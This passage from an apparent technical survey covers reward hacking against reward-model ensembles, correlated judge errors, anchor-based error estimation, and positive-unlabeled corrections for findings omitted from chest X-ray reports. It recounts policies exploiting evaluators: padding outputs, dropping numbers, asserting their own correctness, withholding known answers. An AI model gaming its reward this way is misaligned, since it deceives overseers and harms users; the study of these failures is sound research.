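*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used preferences from real people for two of its three tasks and varied the ensemble members more. The team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model was trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned each language model into five reward models, making 25 per size. A "pretrain ensemble" combined five reward models with different pretraining,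 and a "finetune ensemble" combined five that shared their pretraining.

All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed when choosing among many new outputs. Two models with different pretraining picked a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles benefited from this diversity. With the largest reward models, the summaries of Reddit posts chosen by a pretrain ensemble beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. Combining the models' scores by mean, median or penalty worked about equally well, and using the minimum was generally worse.

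Even the pretrain ensembles shared some errors, and the policies exploited them:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did a measure of how much they copied from the post.
- Summaries trained to be factually consistent with their source became shorter and left out numbers.

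The missing numbers are a clear case of omission. All five reward models for that task checked whether the source supported the summary. "Profits rose" passes this check as well as "profits rose by 12%" does, and with less risk of error, so none of the models rewarded the policy for keeping the number.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the policy's outputs far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. The members then disagree little on the outputs where the ensemble is least reliable.

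Fu and Xue have since compared several of these methods on a small language model. They trained a reward model with eight internal components, called experts, and merged the experts into one network. When enough experts were active during training, the merged model generally kept quality higher during PPO than four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or the uncertainty penalty, and higher than an average of three models' parameters. Quality still declined after its peak. Fu and Xue measured quality mainly with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which could share any gap in those data. In Eisenstein and colleagues' work, a judge not trained on the preference data detected more deterioration than a large reward model that was, which is a sign of the same problem.

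### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much the overlap matters. After adjusting for judges who are always generous or always harsh on a given prompt, they treat each judge's score as true quality plus an error. Part of the error can be shared by all judges, and the rest is specific to each one. Averaging the scores cancels much of the specific part but none of the shared part.

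Suppose there are k judges whose errors each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the ensemble's error is then

σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

With no correlation, five judges cut the variance to a fifth. With a correlation of 0.6, they cut it only to 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68 of its original value. The same result can be expressed as an effective number of independent judges:

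effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For five judges with a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. For a hundred such judges it is about 1.66, and it stays below 1/0.6, or about 1.67, however many are added.

The remaining error matters more when a policy searches for high scores, because the highest-scoring output often has a large positive error. Afrin and Shihab prove that if large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the ensemble overrates the highest-scoring of N outputs by at most √(2v ln N) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. If each judge's error has standard deviation σ, this limit for 32 outputs is about 2.6σ with one judge, 2.2σ with five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 1.2σ with five independent judges.

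Real judges share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one.

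Using models from several developers does not guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. Kohli tried voting rules that weight judges by their accuracy, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

A high effective number is not a guarantee either, especially for a rare feature. Suppose five judges make independent errors with variance 1, but all five also score a report 2 points too low whenever it mentions calcium in the aorta, which happens in 2% of reports. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.07, and the effective number is 3.9 out of a possible 5. The ensemble still scores reports that mention calcium 2 points too low, just as a single judge would. The correlation is low because it is calculated over all reports, and the shared error affects only 2% of them.

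### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, developers cannot find such gaps by studying how the judges' scores vary. An example with two reports is enough to show how the proof works.

1. Suppose every judge gives a score of 7 both to the report that mentions the enlarged heart and to the one that doesn't.
2. In one possible world, the heart doesn't matter. Both reports deserve a 7, and the judges are right.
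3. In another possible world, the complete report deserves an 8 and the incomplete one a 6. Every judge scores the first 1 point too low and the second 1 point too high.
4. The scores are identical in both worlds, so anything calculated from them is identical too, including the mean, the minimum and the amount of disagreement.

The same construction works for any set of scores. Adding any amount to the true quality of an output and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. In the proof, these changes must average zero over the possible outputs, as the +1 and −1 do here, so the overall average doesn't reveal them either.

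Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between judges, which fits Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement among similar reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. All five judges may agree because they are right or because they all missed the heart. The errors that make them disagree may largely cancel in the mean. Sending human reviewers the outputs the judges disagree on most can therefore lead reviewers away from an omission that all the judges share.

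An outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, can break the deadlock. A radiologist's reading of the film could serve as one, for instance in a random audit. But anchors contain errors too, and when there is only one anchor, its errors look like the ensemble's. If the radiologist underrates a report by 1 point, all five judges appear to overrate it by 1 point.

Their solution is to use two anchors. Let e be the ensemble's error on a report, and let a₁ and a₂ be the errors of the two anchors, with all three averaging zero. The ensemble's score minus the first anchor's score is e − a₁, and the ensemble's score minus the second anchor's is e − a₂. Multiply these two differences and average the products over many reports:

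average of (e − a₁)(e − a₂) = average of e²

The other terms vanish if the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's error, leaving only the variance of the ensemble's error, including the shared part. Afrin and Shihab ran a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. As they made the anchor noisier, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the estimate from two stayed at about 0.62.

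These conditions are hard to meet. If both anchors are models that read the radiologist's report, and the report leaves out the heart, they make the same error as the ensemble and the method underestimates the problem. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. Even when the method works, it measures only the size of the ensemble's error, so someone still has to find out which feature causes it.

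Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models suggest that suitable anchors are hard to find outside tasks with checkable answers. They used two reward models from different families as anchors. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where each tended to favour answers that the other ranked low. Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guarantee for the mathematics problems. With 80 problems, the safety margin was about 0.61 while the estimate itself was typically 0.017, so the guarantee was too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

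Ensembles still brought some benefit. In a test on school mathematics, a small model wrote 32 answers to each problem and five reward models scored them. Averaging the five scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single reward model, and it overrated the selected answers less. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean at selecting correct answers. The small model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so this is weak evidence about stronger policies. In a separate test, four reward models from three families had an effective number of only about 1.5.

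### What happens as the ensemble grows

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the best achievable result if its members are unbiased. The proof assumes that the members are independent draws from some source, such as repeated training runs, and that the policy optimally balances their mean score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Members are unbiased if their average score for each output, taken over infinitely many draws, would equal the true reward. The expected gap in true reward then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so quadrupling the number of members roughly halves the gap.

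The same theorem applies when members share a bias, and the policy then converges to the one that is best for the biased average. If every member is trained on CheXbert's labels, adding members gives an increasingly precise estimate of a reward that leaves out the features those labels miss.

The guarantee for unbiased members also weakens when the drift penalty is small. For rewards between −1 and 1, one factor in the bound can be as large as e^(2/β)/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. That is about 7 when β is 1 and about 5 billion when β is 0.1. This is a worst case, and real training may go far better, but the theorem does not guarantee that a modest ensemble can withstand aggressive optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles.

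In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator model would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the correct answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed, although the reward kept rising. The trained model had learned to write empty assurances, for example that the only logical conclusion was that its answer was correct.

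Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Averaging log-probabilities gives a lot of weight to a single very low probability. If three evaluators put the chance of "yes" at 99% and one puts it at 1%, the combined score is equivalent to 31%. The collapse therefore suggests that none of the four reliably gave the false solutions a very low chance of "yes".

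Outside evidence worked much better than extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training problems, accuracy fell only slightly, and with 10% it stayed stable. The failure here was that evaluators asked to judge correctness gave credit to wrong answers, but the same kind of overlap can also make a policy withhold true statements.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found this. They trained two language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. To discourage guessing, they made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. These strict judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire.

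Among the 750 training questions, the untrained model correctly answered only twelve about former states. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of these answers. On questions outside the training set, the two models trained with the vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had named correctly before training. Models trained with the correct answers refused at most 2%. The vote failed because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

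Models trained by single strict judges could still name most of the former capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance prevented them from saying "I don't know", the models answered 90–95% of these questions correctly. The missing answers were also hard to notice, because the models' overall accuracy and refusal rate were similar to those of models trained with equally strict but random rejections. A policy that still detects enlarged hearts could likewise stop reporting them without anyone noticing.

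### Members that draw on different evidence

The ensemble members in all these failures shared a weakness, so the failures don't rule out an ensemble whose members learn from different evidence. A direct test for chest X-rays would compare two ensembles of equal size. The reward models in one would all be trained on a single labeller's output, while those in the other would each be trained on a different source, such as text labels, radiologists' readings of the films or later scans. No such comparison appears to have been published.

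The closest evidence comes from image generation. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) used one reward from HPS, a model of which pictures people prefer, and another from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. Training on HPS alone produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that often failed to match the prompt. Training on the detector alone produced simple pictures centred on the objects. On a separate benchmark, training on both rewards gave better realism and consistency with the prompt than training on either alone.

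But neither reward reliably penalised malformed objects and bodies, and the trained models drew distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images, where one image in each pair had such a defect and the other did not. HPS scored the image without the defect higher in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

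They then built a reward specifically for these defects. They took a model that can interpret images and used about 200 example images to refine the instructions it followed when looking for defects. It preferred the sound image in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to the ensembles raised realism far more than adding other rewards did:

| Rewards used in training | Realism | Consistency with the prompt |
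|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.355 | 0.242 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.296 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.291 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.481 | 0.319 |
| Four existing rewards | 0.495 | 0.337 |
| HPS and defect reward | 0.576 | 0.300 |
| HPS, object detector and defect reward | 0.577 | 0.334 |

An ensemble of two rewards that included the defect reward produced more realistic pictures than an ensemble of four that did not. The number of members evidently mattered less than whether one of them could detect the defect. However, adding the defect reward to HPS and the detector lowered the aesthetics score from 0.596 to 0.521. The comparison is also not a clean test of different label sources, because Hong and colleagues had to notice the defects and collect examples before they could build the defect reward. Xia and colleagues use a preference model to fill gaps in a rubric, which comes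 closer to covering features that nobody has named.

Adding a reward to an ensemble can also create new problems. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that training on a preference reward alone sometimes produced attractive pictures that lacked requested content. The paper's remedy is to add rewards for faithfulness to the prompt, but rewarding recognisable content can encourage the policy to insert extra objects. When prompted for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a trained model also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

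In chest X-ray reporting, different rewards in an ensemble may rely on the same evidence. For example, ARIVE's CheXbert and RadGraph rewards both miss the heart when the radiologist's text doesn't mention it. CheXbert also learned partly from a rule-based labeller, so an ensemble of those two may share some mistakes about wording.

Suppose a developer adds a model that examines the film and recognises the unreported heart finding. The four existing members count the blank label as "no", so each gives 2/3 to a report that mentions the finding and 1 to a report that omits it. The new member gives the opposite scores. The mean is then 0.73 for the true report and 0.93 for the incomplete one, so training on the mean still teaches the policy to omit the finding. The minimum is 2/3 for both, so training on the minimum favours neither report.

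With a weighted mean, the new member needs more than half of the total weight to reverse the result. The five scores alone can't justify giving it that much, because they would be the same if the new member were wrongly detecting enlarged hearts. Checking it against a sample of films that radiologists have read directly could show whether it is right. The developer could also stop the other four members from treating the blank as a "no". They would then score the two reports equally, and the new member would make the mean favour the true report however little weight it had.

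## The case for treating a missing label as unknown

Supporters of the fourth remedy want all training, with or without an ensemble, to stop counting blanks as "no". They accept that the labels will stay incomplete, because radiologists will keep leaving findings out of reports and nobody will reread hundreds of thousands of films. But they argue that if the developer knows about how many of the blanks are really positives, the policy can learn roughly what it would have learned from complete labels.

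### Learning from positives and blanks

The method comes from positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of machine learning for data with some known positives and no known negatives. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of adverts, where people who don't click may still be interested. It also cites medical records, which list only the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, although many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where records of sightings show where people saw a species but not where it is absent.

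Such data has a class prior, α, which is the share of all cases that are truly positive, and a label rate, c, which is the share of those positives that are labelled. The share of all cases labelled positive is therefore αc. If 12% of reports mention an enlarged heart, the true share could be 12% with complete recording, 20% with a label rate of 60%, or 40% with a label rate of 30%. Because the same labels fit all three, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, call the estimation of c ill-defined. A developer has to get α or c from another source, or make a further assumption about the data.

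Most methods also assume that positives go unrecorded at random. Every enlarged heart then has the same chance c of getting a label, whether the enlargement is slight or massive and whether the patient is in intensive care or at a clinic. Under this assumption, for any film:

probability of a positive label = c × probability that the finding is present

A developer can therefore train an ordinary model to predict the label and divide its output by c. If the model predicts a 45% chance of a label and c is 0.6, the finding is 75% likely to be present. Even without knowing c, the developer can trust the model's ranking of the films, because those most likely to have a label are also the most likely to show the finding. Random omission only makes the threshold for mentioning a finding too high, at the 1/(2c) given earlier.

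### How often radiologists leave findings out

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this idea to chest X-ray reports. They first measured how much the reports omit, using 332 X-rays from the CheXpert collection that covered different age groups, both sexes, and reports with and without an effusion. Four radiologists enrolled, but only two contributed more than five readings, so the analysis uses only those two radiologists' readings. A finding counted as present if either of them marked it as probably or definitely present.

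| Finding | Of the cases present, not mentioned in the report | Of the cases not mentioned, present on the film |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The last column shows why a developer can't just turn blanks into "yes". Even for the heart finding, which had the highest omission rate, about 93% of the blanks were true negatives.

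These samples are small, so with 14 omissions among 32 hearts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 61%. The either-reader standard probably raises the rates, because it counts findings that only one radiologist saw, so some of the "omissions" may be disagreements between radiologists.

Yet a second set of films in the same paper, 500 CheXpert studies in which five radiologists determined the findings by majority vote, suggests that the problem is larger. The label was blank for 102 of 151 enlarged hearts (68%), 52% of atelectasis cases and 19% of effusions. Part of the difference may arise because these labels come from CheXbert, which can miss a finding that the report mentions. But if 68% is right, the label rate for enlarged hearts is only 32%, and a policy does best by never mentioning them when that rate is below one-half.

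### Pairs of reports that differ in one finding

Kobayashi and colleagues train with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO learns from pairs of outputs in which one is marked as preferred. It makes the preferred output more probable relative to the other, measuring both against a reference policy, and needs no separate reward model. Here the label decides which output is preferred, so a wrong label trains the policy toward the wrong behavior, much as a wrong reward does.

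They build each pair in three steps:

1. The policy writes a report for a film.
2. An editor, the language model GPT-OSS 120B, corrects what the report says about one target finding so that it agrees with the radiologist's report.
3. The editor produces one version that mentions the target finding and one that leaves it out, without touching the sentences about anything else.

One version might read "Heart is mildly enlarged. Small left pleural effusion" and the other "Small left pleural effusion." The shorter version leaves the heart out, as an intensive-care report might, rather than calling it normal. Since the two differ only in whether they mention the heart, the choice between them gives the policy a separate signal about it, which a single score for a whole report can't do.

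The targets are narrow categories: small effusions and mild atelectasis, each on the left, right or both sides, and mild enlargement of the heart. Random omission is more plausible within such a category. Radiologists may well leave out small effusions more often than large ones, but they could still treat most small left effusions alike.

A radiologist who audited 70 of these pairs judged 67 of the 69 rated ones usable. The results were weakest for the 20 pairs built from recorded positives. The preferred report was clearly correct for the film in only 14 of them, mainly because the original reports had been more certain than a single frontal view could justify. The original radiologists had probably also seen a side view. The correction assumes that every recorded positive is true, but this small sample suggests that a policy that sees only one view may not be able to confirm some of them.

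### The corrected loss, term by term

Let q be the probability that the policy gives to the version with the finding being the better one. On a film that shows the finding, the loss is −ln q, which is small when q is near 1. On a film that doesn't, it is −ln(1 − q). Four averages are enough for the derivation:

- A is the average of −ln q over films with the finding.
- B is the average of −ln(1 − q) over the same films.
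- C is the average of −ln(1 − q) over films without the finding.
- D is the average of −ln(1 − q) over all films.

With complete labels, training would minimise

αA + (1 − α)C

The developer can't compute C, because no film is a confirmed negative. But all films together are a mixture of those with the finding and those without, so

D = αB + (1 − α)C

Rearranging gives (1 − α)C = D − αB, and substituting this into the complete-label loss gives

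corrected loss = αA + D − αB

D is calculated as if every film were a negative. Subtracting αB removes the positives' contribution to D, and adding αA puts them back with the right label. The developer can compute D from all films, and can estimate A and B from the recorded positives if these are typical of all positives, but α has to come from another source.

Suppose 50 of 100 films show an enlarged heart and the reports record 30 of them. The policy gives q = 0.8 on every film with an enlarged heart and q = 0.2 on every film without one. Then A is 0.223, B is 1.609 and D is 0.916, so the corrected loss is 0.112 + 0.916 − 0.805 = 0.223. The table compares this with the loss if the policy became less sure about enlarged hearts:

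| Treatment of the labels | Loss at q = 0.8 | Loss at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete labels | 0.223 | 0.367 |
| Blanks count as "no" | 0.500 | 0.448 |
| Corrected loss | 0.223 | 0.367 |

When missing labels count as "no", the policy lowers its loss by becoming less confident about hearts it had recognised. Correcting for the missing labels makes that drop in confidence raise the loss, just as it would with complete labels.

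The correction offsets the effect of the 20 hidden hearts without identifying them. Those hearts still push the policy towards leaving the heart out, but the correction makes the recorded hearts push harder towards mentioning it. The strength of a push is the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of q. At q = 0.8, the hidden hearts push with a strength of 0.16 and the recorded ones with a strength of 0.26, so the net push is 0.10 in the right direction. If blanks count as "no", the recorded hearts push with a strength of only 0.06, and the net push is 0.10 in the wrong direction.

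D − αB estimates a loss on films without the finding. That loss can't be negative, but in a small batch the estimate can drop below zero, and training could then keep lowering the total by making αB larger. To prevent this, Kobayashi and colleagues replace any negative estimate with zero. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from stored data, describes the same fix.

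### What the correction recovered

In a controlled test, Kobayashi and colleagues took films with confirmed positive and negative labels and deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive mentions at random. They then trained MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, with and without the correction. They also tried Dr-DPO, a general method for noisy preferences. The table gives each trained model's sensitivity, the share of true findings that its reports mention, on 5,000 test images per finding:

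| Finding and share of mentions deleted | Uncorrected | Dr-DPO | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, 0% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Effusion, 10% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Effusion, 20% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Effusion, 30% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart, 0% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Enlarged heart, 10% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Enlarged heart, 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart, 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

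For effusions, the corrected method's sensitivity stayed at 0.76 to 0.77 throughout, while the uncorrected method's fell to 0.69 and then partly recovered to 0.73. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of that movement may be chance. The correction caused few extra false alarms. With 30% of mentions deleted, specificity (the share of films without the finding whose reports don't claim it) was 0.95 with the correction and 0.93 without it for effusions, and 0.87 with it and 0.91 without it for hearts.

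Dr-DPO did worst on effusions with 30% of mentions deleted. It gives less weight to pairs with an unusually high loss, because mislabelled pairs are expected to have one. But once the policy has begun to learn the omissions, pairs with hidden positives no longer have an unusually high loss, so Dr-DPO doesn't reduce their weight. It also uses no information about how many hidden positives there are.

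The conditions were ideal for the correction, because the omissions were random and Kobayashi and colleagues supplied the true α of 0.5. In another run, with 20% of effusion mentions deleted, they supplied wrong values. An α of 0.4 lowered sensitivity to 0.69, the same as with no correction. An α of 0.6 raised sensitivity to 0.81 but reduced specificity from 0.95 to 0.93.

The paper's advice on which way to err is inconsistent. The appendix recommends a slightly high α because of this result, while the main text calls a low α the safe choice. The better choice depends on how common the finding is. Half of the test films showed an effusion, but the narrow targets typically appear in 1% to 5% of films. Among 1,000 films of which 3% show the finding, the higher α would catch one or two more cases but also produce about 19 more false alarms.

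Nobody knows α for real reports, so Kobayashi and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell recorded positives from blanks, then looking for a score so high that only true positives reach it. If 30% of recorded positives and 3% of blanks score that high, about 10% of the blanks are probably positive. They also make a second estimate using the five radiologists' readings.

They then trained three models on real reports from two hospital collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The results below combine effusion, atelectasis and enlarged heart:

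| Collection and model | Sensitivity, uncorrected | Sensitivity, corrected | Specificity, uncorrected | Specificity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, LLaVA-Rad | 77.3% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% |
| CheXpert, MedGemma | 82.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| CheXpert, NV-Reason | 83.4% | 84.7% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Rad | 77.2% | 82.5% | 91.3% | 88.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
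| MIMIC-CXR, NV-Reason | 87.9% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 82.0% |

The correction raised sensitivity in all six cases, by 1.0 to 5.3 points, and lowered specificity in four. LLaVA-Rad's specificity fell the most from its level before preference training, which was 89.0% on CheXpert. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that they set α too high or that the model was already tuned to avoid false alarms. Training a model to imitate the radiologists' reports harmed detection far more. It cut MedGemma's sensitivity on CheXpert from 81.6% to 65.8%, which fits the claim that models inherit omissions.

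These large tests can't show whether the policy finds hidden positives, because they use only findings that the original report affirms or denies. The direct evidence comes from the 500 films that five radiologists read, where the corrected method reported more of the hidden atelectasis than the uncorrected one. But Kobayashi and colleagues write that this sample, which contained only 20 hidden effusions, is too small to establish consistent improvements.

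### Why the correction failed for enlarged hearts

On the same 500 films, the correction recovered no more of the hidden enlarged hearts than uncorrected training did. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the labels missing some kinds of enlarged heart more often than others. They used MedGemma's numerical representations of the images to test whether recorded and hidden positives could come from the same distribution. They found no sign of a difference for atelectasis (p = 0.98) or effusion (p = 0.94), but the 46 recorded enlarged hearts differed from the 102 hidden ones (p = 0.016).

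A difference of this kind undermines the correction because the correction uses recorded enlarged hearts to represent unrecorded ones. Suppose half of all enlarged hearts are severe, with a label rate of 60%, and half are mild, with a label rate of 10%. The average rate is 35%, close to the 32% in the 500 films. On a film with an obvious mild enlargement, a policy trained on uncorrected labels learns to prefer mentioning the heart with a probability of 10%. The correction in effect divides this by the average label rate, which gives 0.10/0.35, or 29%. This is still below 50%, so the policy prefers to leave the heart out. More generally, the correction makes the policy prefer to mention a clearly visible finding only if that finding's label rate is more than half the average.

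Selective omission also distorts the estimate of α. If hidden positives are subtler than recorded ones, a smaller share of them will score highly on the classifier. In the earlier example, 30% of recorded positives scored above the cut-off. If only 10% of hidden positives do, and they make up 10% of the blanks, then 1% of blanks score that high. The estimate is then 1% divided by 30%, or 3.3%, instead of 10%, and the developer would correct too little.

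The evidence from the hearts is one finding with a modest p-value, and a sample with 20 hidden effusions could easily miss a real difference. But the controlled test makes selective omission the most likely explanation. When Kobayashi and colleagues deleted heart mentions at random, the correction worked, with a sensitivity of 0.78 against 0.68. The policy could evidently learn to report enlarged hearts, so the real reports probably differed in their pattern of omission.

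This makes the heart the decisive test of the approach. Radiologists leave findings out for reasons, and Kobayashi and colleagues use an enlarged heart in intensive care as an example to motivate the method. A correction that works only when omissions have no pattern will miss the omissions that radiologists make most consistently. Splitting findings into narrow types was supposed to help, but the type "mild enlargement of the heart" still includes both intensive-care and clinic patients.

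Similar corrections for rewards in reinforcement learning have the same weakness. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that a checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers at fixed rates, and derive a reward that is correct on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often rewards flip and adjusts the GRPO update to match. Both treat errors as random. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, object that real checkers tend to make systematic errors, so the finding that errors only slow training may not apply to them. Rad and colleagues also reached that finding, for a checker that does better than chance.

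### Keeping a belief instead of a verdict

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) addresses an earlier version of this problem in robotics. It studies reward machines, which are charts of the stages of a task. A robot earns reward by moving from one stage to the next, and a labelling function determines when it has done so by detecting events such as "the light is red". If the detector is unreliable, the robot can either round each detection to yes or no or keep a probability for each stage.

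Rounding can teach dangerous behaviour. In one simulated task, a car that can see only forwards has to cross a junction, collect a package and return. If it reverses through the junction, it can't see the light. If the light is green more often than red, rounding records a "no" for running a red light, the same label the unmentioned heart received. Training then favours reversing through without waiting for green.

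A robot that keeps a probability can still go wrong if it treats linked errors as separate pieces of evidence. In another task, a cleaning robot waits outside a kitchen where each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. If the robot updates its belief at every step as though the dishes had a fresh one-in-three chance of being clean, after ten steps it is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%, sure that they are clean. The correct probability is still one in three, because nothing in the kitchen has changed.

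Li and colleagues instead train a network to predict the stage of the task from everything the robot has seen and done. In both simulations, the resulting policy performed about as well as one that knew the true stage, while rounding failed completely at the junction and step-by-step updating did so in the kitchen. However, the network's supervised training requires the true stage as the target. For chest X-rays, the equivalent would be films with already confirmed findings.

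### Allowing for selective omission

Bekker and colleagues try to relax the assumption of random omission by giving each positive its own label rate, called a propensity score. They weight each recorded positive by one divided by that rate. If intensive-care reports record 20% of enlarged hearts and clinic reports record 80%, an enlarged heart recorded in intensive care counts as five positives and one recorded in the clinic counts as 1.25. For each one recorded in intensive care, four go unrecorded and training treats them as negatives, so the method also adds a negative example with a weight of −4 to cancel them.

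With the true rates, this method is correct on average even when omission is selective. But the rates can't vary with everything visible on the film. If they could, a film that rarely gets a label might show a healthy heart or an enlarged one that radiologists ignore, and the data would fit both. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the label rate depends on fewer facts than the diagnosis does, for example only on the hospital ward. In that case, omission is random within each ward, and each ward has its own α. This assumption would hold for enlarged hearts if radiologists in intensive care skipped severe and mild cases equally often, which seems doubtful.

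Later methods estimate the rates more flexibly. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) presents a method that learns the diagnosis and the label rate together, and it matched or beat earlier methods on 20 datasets. *PUe* (2026) estimates the rates with a neural network and rescales the resulting weights. It also warns that underestimating the rates does the most harm. If the true rate is 10% and the estimate is 5%, each recorded heart counts as 20 positives instead of 10.

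Another option is to assume that positives are less likely to be labeled the harder they are to distinguish from negatives. Bekker and Davis show that the ranking of cases is then preserved, as it is when labels are omitted at random, but dividing by c no longer gives the right probabilities. The assumption fits subtle findings better than intensive care, where radiologists may not mention a plainly enlarged heart.

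*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) avoids such assumptions by using a confidence score for each recorded positive, which is the probability that a case like it is truly positive. The method weights each recorded positive by this score divided by the estimated probability that such a case gets a label. Suppose two recorded hearts both have a confidence of 90%, but films like the first get a label 45% of the time and films like the second only 9%. The first gets a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 10, so the kinds of case that radiologists usually skip count for more. The developer doesn't need to know α or c, and the confidence scores can be systematically too high or too low as long as their order is right.

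The method aims to rank positives above negatives, and Kumagai and colleagues measure how often it does so for a random pair of one positive and one negative. In tests where the labels recorded a non-random 10% of positives, it was the best or statistically level with the best on all six main datasets. But the gains were often small. It ranked 89.8% of pairs correctly on pictures of handwritten digits, against 88.3% for a similar method that assumes random omission, and 86.4% against 86.2% on photographs of everyday objects. On two further datasets, which had confidence scores from human annotators, it was level with the best alternatives.

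The confidence scores in the main tests also came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples. Kumagai and colleagues used these examples only to produce the scores, and point out that many organisations already have such scores from existing systems. But for chest X-rays, a confidence model trained on radiologists' reports would probably have the same omissions as the reports, while one trained on fresh readings of the films would provide an outside check. All these methods for selective omission train classifiers, so using them to train a policy that writes reports would mean extending them.

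### When there are no recorded positives

Every method here needs some recorded positives. Kumagai and colleagues formally require that each kind of positive have some chance of getting a label. Without recorded positives, A and B cannot be estimated for the corrected loss, and a label rate of zero would give each recorded case an infinite weight.

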